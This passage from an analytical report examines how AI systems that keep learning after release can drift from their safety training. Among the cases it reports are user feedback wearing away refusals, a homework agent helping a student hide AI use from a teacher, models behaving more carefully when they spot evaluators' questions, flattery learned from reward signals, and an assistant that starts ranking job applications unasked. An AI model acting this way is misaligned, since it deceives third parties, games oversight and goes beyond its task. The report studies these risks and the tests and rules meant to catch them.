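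Redwood Research also checked whether companies consider this kind of spread when they assess a model's risks. Of the reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's on Claude Mythos discussed it. The reports on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1, xAI's Grok 4.1, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark did not, although Meta did assess the overall risk of losing control. Companies have since released newer models, and their later reports may differ.

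Anthropic was not worried, mainly because it judged Mythos too poor at long, secret plans to spread a goal unnoticed. Redwood Research largely agreed, but expected that reason to stop applying soon. It also criticized the report for leaving the issue out of its overall risk assessment. It considers spread during deployment the most likely way for AI systems to become consistently hostile in the near future. It rates the chance as quite low with current models, though lasting memory would raise it.

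### What readable notes make possible

Text memory is still much easier to supervise than altered weights, because people can read and delete individual notes. Software can also examine notes before the agent uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a check that predicts from the retrieved notes whether the answer will be unsafe. It caught 97 and 98 percent of the violations in two held-out tests. Most of these violations were leaks, such as one patient's details appearing in a reply to another, which are easier to recognize than a gradual change in values.

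Filtering notes one at a time would not have helped much in Zhao's experiment, because each note was harmless alone and the damage came from how together they pushed the agent toward action. Deleting a note may also come too late, because the agent may already have included it in a summary, or another copy of the agent may have saved it.

The number of possible combinations makes testing difficult. An agent that writes ten notes on each of 250 working days has 2,500 after a year. If it retrieves three at a time, there are

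2,500 × 2,499 × 2,498 ÷ 6 ≈ 2.6 billion

possible sets. Most would never come up together, but a tester can't easily tell which will.

Watching an agent over time can also mislead, because its tasks may change as its memory grows. Al-Tawaha and colleagues had an email assistant work through 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, covering the months before the company collapsed. Its violations increased, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails had become more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of the memory at different stages and asked the assistant the same questions with each copy and with no memory. Violations caused by memory still rose as the memory grew, and shuffling the order of events made little difference. A firm could run the same test on its own agent, but the result would apply only to the memory the agent had when tested.

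## Who sets the values of a system trained by its users

OpenClaw, the personal agent that keeps its notes in text files, can also learn by changing its weights. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that trains the model behind the agent on its user's replies. The user doesn't have to rate anything or prepare examples. If the user asks for a correction or repeats a request, the software treats that as a sign that the last answer was poor.

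OpenAI and Cursor also trained models on people's reactions, but the companies chose which reactions counted, tested each new version and decided whether to release it. OpenClaw-RL can train a model toward one person's wishes without any company checking the result.

### How a reply changes the weights

Each exchange with the user can become a training example:

1. *Answer.* The model answers a request, and the user replies.
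2. *Score.* A judge, which is another language model, reads the answer and the reply. It gives the answer 1 if the user seems satisfied, −1 if not and 0 if it can't tell.
3. *Hint.* If the reply shows what the answer should have done differently, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Use plain sentences and no bold headings."
4. *Compare.* The software adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely each token of the old answer would then have been.
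5. *Update.* After collecting 16 examples, the software adjusts the weights while the agent goes on working.

In the simplest version, the training signal for each token is

advantage = score + log (probability with the hint ÷ probability without it).

Suppose that the user disliked an answer, so the score is −1. The answer contained a bold heading, to which the model gave a probability of 60 percent without the hint and 15 percent with it. It also contained the casual word "so", whose probability rises from 5 to 20 percent with the hint. Then

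bold heading: −1 + ln(0.15 ÷ 0.60) ≈ −2.39;

"so": −1 + ln(0.20 ÷ 0.05) ≈ 0.39.

Training makes the heading less likely and the casual word more likely, although both appeared in the same rejected answer. The model acts as its own teacher, as in Shenfeld's self-distillation, but it learns from an ordinary user's complaint instead of an expert's answer.

### A student who doesn't want to sound like AI

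Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A language model played a student who used the agent for school mathematics problems and did not want the homework to look AI-written. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model. The model playing the student also scored how well the agent's first answer to each problem suited the student, and before training the score was 0.17.

| Training signal | After 8 updates | After 16 updates |
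|---|---|---|
| Scores alone | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Hints alone | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Both | 0.76 | 0.81 |

After 36 problems, the agent had replaced its bold type and neatly separated steps with a more casual style. In a second test, a simulated teacher used an agent to mark the finished homework and wanted specific, friendly comments. After 24 rounds of marking, comments such as "Correct. Well done!" had grown into several sentences of warm praise. Each agent had learned to please its own user, and neither was rewarded for telling the teacher that an AI had done the homework.

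The experiment shows how quickly a model can take on a user's aims. It is weaker evidence that the new training overcame a limit set by earlier training, because a small model would probably have agreed to write casually from the start, and the researchers did not test refusals. It is also unclear what the student asked for, since the main text describes a student trying to hide the use of AI, but the instructions in the current version's appendix forbid the student to ask for that.

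The method would still tend to weaken a model's limits on what it will do for users. The judge is told to define success as fulfilling the user's intent and to treat any request to redo an answer as negative feedback. If the model declined to disguise its work and the student asked again, the refusal would probably score −1. The homework test also had no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point, although the software limited the size of each update.

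The student supplied the replies, but the researchers decided that the goal was to satisfy the user. They could have told the judge to mark down answers that deceive other people, but the software is open source, so a user could delete that instruction.

### Changing a model by instruction or by reward

At present, developers let customers adjust a model mainly through instructions. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, businesses that build on the model can change its default behavior within limits Anthropic sets, and users can change it further if the business allows it. A shop, for instance, may restrict Claude to questions about its products but may not turn it against the shop's customers. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, sets a similar order: OpenAI's fixed rules, the deployer's instructions, the user's instructions, and then defaults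 that either of them can change. Both documents include some limits that no customer can remove, such as those on help with weapons of mass destruction.

This order depends on what the model learned in alignment training. When a student asks the model to disguise homework help, it weighs the request against its trained values, which stay the same for the next student. A reward, however, changes the weights that hold those values. If students' complaints train the model, enough complaints could remove its reluctance without any student persuading it.

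Stored notes can also make a model refuse less often while its weights stay fixed, so the contrast is not absolute. And a developer could choose which user replies count as training data, and so preserve much of the current division of authority in a system that learns. For example, the developer's software could ignore complaints about refusals that the developer wants to keep. The division of authority would then depend on who runs the training as well as on what the model has learned.

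### Who controls the data, the reward and the weights

A developer can train one shared model on all its users' reactions, as Cursor does with Composer, or host a separate adapter for each customer. Alternatively, a deployer can own the weights and train them itself. The table shows how control would usually be divided in each case.

| | Shared learning run by the developer | Separate adapters on the developer's servers | Weights the deployer owns |
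|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of data | Users supply it and the developer selects | The customer selects and the developer can screen | The deployer |
| Choice of reward | The developer | The customer, within what the developer allows | The deployer |
| Who can inspect changes | The developer | The developer, and the customer if the developer allows it | The deployer |
| Who can reverse them | The developer, for everyone at once | The developer, or the customer on request | The deployer, if it saved the earlier weights |
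| Limits besides the trained ones | Tests before release, filters | Tests of each adapter, filters, the power to stop service | The law, and any license terms |

Shared learning gives the developer the most power to correct a mistake, but a mistake also reaches everyone, as it did with GPT-4o. Individual customers have almost no say in what the model learns. With separate adapters, a bad lesson affects only one customer, and the developer can remove the adapter. The developer can also screen the customer's whole dataset before training, but this means examining the customer's data, and the developer may be reluctant to turn away a customer who pays well.

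When a deployer owns the weights, outsiders can't see what the model has learned, and the deployer may not know either. By default, OpenClaw-RL deletes its record of conversations and scores at each weight update, so that the record always matches a single version of the model. A deployer who noticed a bad habit in June could not trace it to a conversation in March unless they had kept a separate copy of the record.

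Running such a system at home is also expensive for now. The researchers used eight graphics chips to serve and train a model with only 4 billion weights. But in March, Gen-Verse's *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), the project's software page, announced support for adapters and for Tinker, a service that trains models in the cloud. With Tinker, a user can choose the data and the reward while a company's computers do the training. Hosting a model does not by itself show the company what a customer is teaching it, so any oversight depends on what the company checks.

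### The case for leaving control to deployers

Privacy is the simplest argument for letting deployers run the training. The *OpenClaw-RL* project's introduction says that when users host the system themselves, "your data stays with you" and only their own feedback drives the training. A doctor or lawyer might be unable to use a system that sent every correction to its developer.

Other reasons are local knowledge, which both Patel and Khurram Javed emphasize, and differences in what people want. The *OpenClaw-RL* tests also include a teaching assistant who wants detailed comments, while the teacher wants friendly ones. No developer needs to settle that disagreement. People also differ on more serious matters, such as how frankly a model should discuss religion or death, and it is hard to see why one company should decide them for everyone.

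These arguments are strongest for facts, style and matters that mostly concern the user, and much weaker when the learning affects someone else. A firm may know better than any developer how its customers like to hear about a price rise, but this knowledge gives it no special authority to decide whether its agent may lie to them.

In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), on the legal site Lawfare, Georgetown law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend is concerned about what happens when control passes to people with less expertise. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, and a software company adapts the developer's model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent then uses the tool for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate illegally against clients.

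The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it. The developer would have known how to test for it but no longer controlled the model. The software company was somewhere in between. Wilf-Townsend does not say who should pay. Today the companies with the most expertise also create the models' abilities and safeguards, so they are natural targets for regulation. Learning after release would weaken that connection.

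The case could be easier to decide if the software company kept the insurance agent's adapter on its own servers. The company could then compare decisions across clients and remove the adapter, so it would be reasonable to hold it responsible for failing to check the decisions. If the insurance agent owned the weights, a court might have to decide whether to hold responsible an owner who didn't understand the system or a developer who had no access to it.

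Blame is clearer when users misuse a model deliberately, but holding them liable may not prevent the harm. Wilf-Townsend thinks there is a strong argument for liability if users intentionally train a model to break the law. Such users may be hard to find, however, or too poor to pay damages. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses the hope that companies will not release agents with unbounded updates to the general public. That would provide a common minimum of safe behavior only for models that companies keep on their own servers. Anyone can already download and retrain other models, such as the one in the homework experiment.

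### European rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that learn after release, but most do not apply yet. They are among the requirements for high-risk systems, which include those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amendment delaying these requirements took effect on July 27, 2026. According to The National Law Review (2026), the date for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2028. In December 2026, a firm whose hiring system learns from its recruiters does not yet have to meet these requirements, though discrimination and data protection law already apply.

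Once the rules apply, much will depend on whether a change is a "substantial modification". CERRE, a Brussels think tank, sets out the test in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), part of a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Before release, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements. A later change is a substantial modification if the assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The system then counts as new and needs another assessment. A deployer who makes such a change takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

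Under the Act's exception for systems that continue to learn, changes do not count if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Article 15 also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased output shapes what it learns next. A hiring system that learned from the careers of people it had recommended would be at risk, because it would have no data on how the people it rejected might have done.

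The exception depends heavily on how a provider describes the learning. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department regularly retrains a system on the last twelve months of applications, and the system's accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups. Whether that counts as a substantial modification depends partly on what the first assessment covered, and providers can choose how broadly to define its scope. They therefore have a reason to describe future learning as broadly as the assessor will accept, though changes must still stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

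This arrangement suits bounded updates. A provider can't list what thousands of users will teach a system, but it can commit to keeping certain measured results, such as error rates for different groups, within a range. Nobody has an equally good measure of whether a system has become less honest.

CERRE points out that a general-purpose agent could take actions that count as high-risk even if no one deployed it for that purpose. It considers the Act's rule on changes of purpose poorly suited to such cases. On-the-job learning would make them more likely. An assistant that summarizes job applications might learn that recruiters are pleased when it also ranks the applications, and start ranking them without being asked.

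An approved change to one system can also cause problems in others. CERRE imagines a hospital in which one system estimates the risk of an operation and passes its score to others that suggest doses of anesthetic and watch for complications. The first system's provider updates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has tested the other systems on the new scores, and the one that watches for complications may get worse even though no one has changed it. If all the systems kept learning, each could stay within its own plan while the combination became less safe.

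### Testing the compute threshold on small updates

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties began.

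The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count all later training by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle, however much the model changes. Providers of the most powerful models must keep assessing and reducing serious risks throughout that lifecycle. Shared learning run by a developer would fall under this duty, so the developer could not rely on tests of the version it first released.

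The rule is different if someone else modifies the model. Freshfields explains that the Commission considers whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and assumes that it does if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. The modifier then becomes the provider of a new model, but has duties only for the modification. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) confirms that the threshold never applies to the original provider.

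Small updates would almost never reach it. Suppose that the original training took 10²⁵ operations, so that the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per weight for each token. If a firm owns a copy of the model with 100 billion weights, and trains it on 30,000 tokens a day from each of 1,000 workers for 250 days a year, it uses

6 × 10¹¹ × 7.5 × 10⁹ = 4.5 × 10²¹ operations a year.

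At that rate it would take about 740 years to reach the threshold. Reinforcement learning also uses computation to generate and score answers, but even with ten times as much computation it would take 74 years. The calculation adds all the updates together, which may be too strict, because it is unclear from the FAQ whether many small updates count as one modification. If each counted separately, the firm would never become a provider this way.

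The amount of computation is also a poor guide to changes in values. In Qi's experiment, ten harmful examples undid safety training. At 500 tokens each, one pass through them would use 3 × 10¹⁵ operations on this model, about a billionth of the threshold. A deployer could therefore remove most of a model's refusals without becoming its provider.

The Commission designed the threshold to spare small developers from documenting models they had only adapted, and it makes sense for that purpose. The threshold determines who has a provider's duties for a general-purpose model, not who is liable for harm. The guidelines are not legally binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

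Separate adapters on a developer's servers are the hardest case to classify. The guidelines cover later training by a provider or on its behalf, and treat modification by anyone else differently. When a customer chooses the data and the reward but the training runs on the developer's computers, either description could fit. If the training counts as the developer's, the developer would have continuing duties, but if it counts as the customer's modification, the customer would probably have none.

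### Approving changes in advance

Since December 2022, section 515C of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed makers of medical devices to get planned changes approved in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration. In its guidance, the agency asks for a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the agency authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but any other significant change still needs one.

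The manufacturer has to commit to a test before it sees the results. This is a sensible way to regulate learning, but it works best when success is easy to define. A system that looks for tumors can be checked against confirmed diagnoses, and the plan can require that it never miss more tumors than before. For an office assistant, the plan would have to define which changes in judgment were acceptable, and many such changes would show up only in unusual situations.

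Wilf-Townsend discusses proposals that go further. Regulators could require continuous monitoring of models that learn, and might examine each user's version instead of only the one the developer released. That would catch changes that tests before release would miss, but there could be as many versions as users, and monitoring each would mean watching private conversations. Rules could also place more responsibility on companies that adapt models and on the people who use them. Wilf-Townsend warns that wider liability could discourage people from adopting the technology.

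A law could also require developers that sell learning systems to set some limits customers can't change, while leaving style and local knowledge to the customer. This would fit both the argument for local control and the need to protect other people, and no one would have to read every user's conversations. But it would do little about weights people have already downloaded, and it would work only if developers could allow some kinds of learning while blocking others, which Wilf-Townsend treats as an open question.

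## Testing and limiting systems that keep learning

A law can hold a learning system to limits only if someone can measure whether the system is still within them. Tests before release aren't enough on their own, because they show how one set of weights with an empty memory behaved on the testers' questions, and the results apply only as long as the product stays the same.

### How a test result expires

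The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, evaluators find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with known security flaws and writes secure code by default. CodeBot then learns from its users for six months, and the findings go out of date in several ways:

- It works with security researchers, who have good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities, and comes to know more about attacks than the version that evaluators tested.
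- Users object to its refusals. Most of them have legitimate aims, so a model that learns from user satisfaction becomes readier to give way to anyone who objects.
- It learns to recognize the formal, systematic questions that evaluators ask, and is more careful with them than with ordinary users.

The last change would undermine new tests as well as old ones. Frequent testing could make the problem worse if the system also learned from the test sessions, though an operator could avoid this by testing a copy with learning switched off.

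The Initiative suggests that evaluators state how long a result should remain valid and what would trigger a new test. Nobody yet knows how to set that period. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that it should depend on what the system has been learning, because one new kind of work can change the system's refusals more than months of another kind.

### Measuring drift against a known standard

A repeated test is useful only if evaluators can tell a real change from noise. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, the Stanford lecturer Jerry Kaplan (2026) describes tests designed for this. They measure whether a model turns down resources and powers that its task doesn't require, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two tests each use 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts, and the third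 uses 35 requests. Another model classifies the answers, and drift is the difference in the percentage of aligned answers between two versions of the tested model.

Kaplan first ran a null test, in which every version answered every prompt twice. Nothing changed in between, so the true difference was zero. On the first measure, which Kaplan calls self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 points. Two of the 40 comparisons looked statistically significant, the number expected by chance at the 5 percent level.

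Kaplan then deliberately caused drift by fine-tuning two small models on 6,000 medical questions, with subtly harmful answers to some of them. One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can write out its reasoning before it answers. The table shows how much its self-interest score changed, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
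|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75 percent harmful answers would have passed. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off in mid-thought, hid about four-fifths of its drift. The model's reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers, so it does not seem to have been concealing bad intentions. Reasoning may have hidden the drift because the training examples contained none, so they mostly changed how the model answers directly. An operator who later shortened the reasoning to save money could expose the change, so Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

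A single overall score would also have missed the drift. In a preliminary run on seven tendencies, the model trained entirely on harmful advice scored only 2.6 points lower overall, which was within the margin of error, even though its self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. An 18-point fall in one of seven equally weighted scores lowers the average by less than 3 points.

A deployer needs to know how much a model has changed in total since release. Comparing it with a model trained on correct advice isolates the effect of the harmful answers, but misses any change that correct advice also causes. Training on correct advice alone lowered refusals of harmful requests by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off and by 19 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

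The Oxford group hopes that evaluators will eventually monitor the internal mechanisms behind refusals, which could reveal damage before behavior changes. Kaplan's results partly support this. Internal readings of Qwen moved steadily as the share of harmful answers in its training data rose, even while its own answers looked normal. But training on correct advice had already moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the harmful answers then moved it, without making the model more self-interested. Evaluators can therefore use such readings to detect that a model has changed, but they need to compare them with readings after harmless training to judge whether the change is bad.

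### The cost of checking every copy

Small changes in rare behavior take many prompts to detect. Suppose that a developer wants to know whether a model's compliance with harmful requests has risen from 1 to 2 percent. With the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of catching a real rise, each version needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300 prompts.

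The developer has to test the starting model only once, but each customer's copy keeps changing. Checking 1,000 copies every day would take

1,000 × 2,300 = 2.3 million prompts a day

for this one behavior. At 500 tokens per prompt and answer, that is 1.15 million tokens a day for each copy. An agent that did ten tasks of half a million tokens each would use 5 million, so the test would add 23 percent. Ten such tests would more than triple the agent's token use.

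Testing 1,000 copies daily at a 5 percent significance level would also produce about 50 false alarms a day when nothing has changed. Reducing them to one a day would take about 5,000 prompts per copy. The prompts must also be independent. In Kaplan's data, using several wordings of the same question multiplied the variance by up to three.

Large changes take far fewer prompts to detect. About 100 are enough to detect a rise from 1 to 10 percent, so a developer could screen every copy daily for serious damage and run the full test less often. Testing only a random sample of copies would reduce the amount of testing further, but it would probably miss a fault that only one customer's copy had learned.

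### Testing possible histories

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully test a general-purpose system after every update if it learns separately for each user. They propose studying trajectories, the paths a system's behavior can take as it learns. They distinguish three levels of continual learning. At level 1 the system learns within a session, at level 2 it keeps information in an external store between sessions, and at level 3 its weights or other parameters change. One system can combine all three, and a test of such a system has to let each one operate.

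Before release, evaluators would put many copies of a system through long simulated histories. They could write the inputs themselves, simulate users who react to what the system does, or let the system choose its next task. At intervals they would pause the learning and test each copy. For a sales agent, they might run 200 copies through a simulated year, each with a different client, and count how many become misleading. If none did, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ 200 = 1.5 percent, or 150 misleading agents among 10,000 customers. This estimate holds only if the real clients resemble the simulated ones.

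After release, a second model would forecast each copy's future behavior. It would learn from the simulated histories, which pair each system's state and later experiences with its eventual behavior. An operator could then step in before a copy became unsafe.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles to this plan. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow until prediction fails, as in weather forecasting. Suppose evaluators know a copy's state to within 0.001 on some scale, and each update increases the error by 10 percent. The error would then reach 1 after about 73 updates. Measuring the state ten times more precisely would extend the forecast by only 24 updates.

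The other obstacle is that a system may have several stable patterns of behavior, which mathematicians call attractors. Simulations that all settle into a harmless pattern don't rule out a harmful one. The refund experiment by Shao and colleagues may be an example. The agent behaved well for 60 conversations before it suddenly got worse, so a simulation of 50 conversations would have missed the change.

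Developers could choose learning methods that are easier to predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest contractive updates, under which copies of a system in slightly different states grow more alike when they have the same experiences. This would make forecasts more reliable, but the effects of the system's original state would also fade. Those effects could include its alignment training, unless the rule keeps pulling the system back toward the starting model. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not discuss this drawback.

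Something close to trajectory testing already exists for self-driving cars. *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares a deployed planner, the part of the software that decides where the car goes, with each of a series of updated versions. It reports the number of cases that got worse and the worst stage, since a good average can hide both. It also repeats the training with a different random seed to separate the effect of update order from chance. Failures are clearer in driving than in office work, so testing honesty this way will be harder.

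### Keeping what a system learns in text

Since testing will miss some changes, several proposals limit the learning itself. The simplest is to keep the weights fixed and let the system learn only through text that people can read. Kaplan's experiments offer some support for this. Training on harmful medical advice changed Qwen's behavior, but placing 100 harmful exchanges in its prompt did not, at least with reasoning on. With those exchanges in its prompt, though, Qwen left 55 of 790 test prompts unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. Agents' own notes have had worse effects in other experiments, so a text-only rule doesn't prevent changes, but it does make them easier to find and delete.

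It is uncertain how much capability systems would lose if their weights were frozen. *Continual Learning Exam* tested agents that had frozen weights but kept their saved files between assignments, and concluded that continual learning remained a key challenge for them. The loss could be large for skills that people can't put into words, such as a video editor's sense of pacing.

Developers already have a reason to let systems learn through more than text changes. *Macaron-V1* (2026) describes a system that first tests changes to its prompts, skills and tools, then uses the successful results to train new adapters. A company that stopped after the first step would keep its changes readable, but it might fall behind one that took both. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects open-source agents with unbounded updates to appear once continual learning is common. If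 these agents were much more capable, commercial developers might feel they had to offer unbounded updates too.

### A limit on distance

The Oxford group also suggests that regulators require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to be tested again if it goes further. This would allow weight changes but limit how far small ones could add up. Choosing what to measure is difficult. A KL penalty did little to protect refusals in the experiments by Bach and colleagues, so a useful limit would have to cover answers to harmful requests and other sensitive prompts as well as ordinary work.

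Keeping a system close to its past state can make learning harder. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, trained small networks on a series of tasks and found that holding old internal representations in place made later tasks harder to learn. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) found that training on all past tasks helps when tasks change slowly but becomes a burden when they change quickly. A distance limit might therefore hinder a bookkeeping agent very little and a research agent a great deal.

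Commercial pressure against a limit on learning would grow over time. The limit would not hold back a system far below it, but a system that reached it would stop improving, and by then the customer would depend on that system. The developer would have to retest the system, raise the limit, or risk losing the customer to a company that sets no limit.

### Updates that people can undo

Reversible updates restrict learning less than the other limits, because the operator steps in only when something goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it reversed an update to GPT-4o. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest automatic circuit breakers that pause or reverse learning when forecasts become unreliable. The operator could also have a monitor approve each output before the system learns from it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expects this to reduce capability only slightly.

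Storing daily copies is affordable if learning changes only an adapter. An adapter with 100 million weights takes up about 200 megabytes, so daily copies for 1,000 customers come to 73 terabytes a year. Daily copies of a whole model with 100 billion weights would take up a thousand times as much space.

The larger drawback is losing good lessons along with bad ones. If compliance with harmful requests rose gradually from 1 to 2 percent over 50 days, a test that could detect only a one-point rise wouldn't catch it until about day 50, and the customer would lose up to 50 days of useful learning. Customers might resist going back, especially if the fault didn't affect them. Going back also can't unsend the system's emails or erase notes that other agents have copied.

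Competition probably threatens reversibility less than it threatens the other limits, since companies want to be able to undo faulty updates anyway. It may be a greater threat to the rule for when to roll back. A company under pressure could keep every old version and still decide that a small decline in honesty did not justify a rollback.

### Character training before each release

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes daily character training, which would be an extra step in an update cycle like Cursor's. Jackson and colleagues don't report any character training in Composer's cycle, so the cycle's results are not evidence that such training works.

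*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) provides better evidence. After researchers trained several models on 60,000 chemistry examples, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeeded between 20 and 60 percent of the time, up from about 2 percent. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples, less than 5 percent of the total, kept the success rate at about 2 percent. They also prevented most of the loss on tests of the models' values. Installing values from the start of pretraining helped those values last but did not clearly protect against jailbreaks.

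This was a single round of training on harmless material. Williams and colleagues found that safety data barely helped when a model was rewarded for harmful encouragement, so it may also do little in jobs that reward bad conduct. Where the job is harmless, 5 percent more data is a small addition, though the model may start refusing reasonable requests. A competitor could leave out the safety data to save money and market a more compliant product. A deployer that trains its own copy might also leave it out, since nobody else would notice.

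### Leaving continual learning out

In "Is Claude Coding Us Into Irrelevance?", a February 2026 interview with Ross Douthat of the New York Times, Dario Amodei raised the more drastic possibility that the way to make AI safe might be to do without continual learning. Douthat had asked how stable alignment would be once millions of agents were learning continuously. Amodei replied that today's agents meet a huge variety of situations but all have the same fixed weights, as if they were one person, which makes alignment easier. He said continual learning would bring new alignment problems, and he doubted that it was necessary. He was skeptical of international agreements in general but thought that one ruling out a particular technical path might have a chance.

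Progress in 2026 came mostly from better starting models, which is evidence that the drawbacks of this approach are tolerable. They would fall on jobs like those of Patel's editors. Amodei gave Patel an optimistic forecast for continual learning in the same month, so he was not describing a plan to abandon it.

An agreement would need to define clearly what it limits. A ban on weight changes after release would still allow agents to keep notes. It would also allow a company to train and release a new model every hour, as some researchers expect, which would bring back most of the problem. A minimum period for testing between releases would preserve more of what makes fixed weights useful.

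Competitive pressure is strongest against this limit, because a company that observed it alone would give up a whole kind of product. Companies do sometimes hold back. Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. But a company can end a pause when it is ready, whereas giving up continual learning would put it at a disadvantage for as long as others used it.

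### Whether fixed systems are safer

A system that never changes can also become unsafe. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that systems trained by reinforcement learning should go on learning after release whenever they receive a usable measure of success. Outside events change the world, and so do the system's own actions, as when a recommendation service alters its users' tastes. People also change what they want from a system, and situations arise that no training covered. In a small simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed controller eventually fails, while one that keeps learning continues to work. Behdin and colleagues conclude that fixed systems either deteriorate or need people to step in, and that both carry risks.

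This is a good argument against leaving a model in place for years. An old coding assistant might recommend a software library that has since been found insecure, and a fixed refusal policy might not cover a new kind of fraud. The argument is weaker against training a new version, testing it and then replacing the old one. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of learning but object that people decide when it happens, although for safety that control is its main advantage.

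Their case also depends on a measure of success that people can trust. They give click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as examples of reliable feedback. These may accurately record what users did, but training on similar signals has made models flatter people and misdescribe products.

Their best commercial example is Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that continuously learns how to match drivers with riders. It added more than $30 million a year in revenue and shortened waits. Lyft's researchers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and the company alternated between the old and new systems in live use before adopting the new one everywhere. A bad match delays a rider by a few minutes and shows up in the data the same day, but if an office assistant gradually became less honest with clients, its deployer might have no data showing it.
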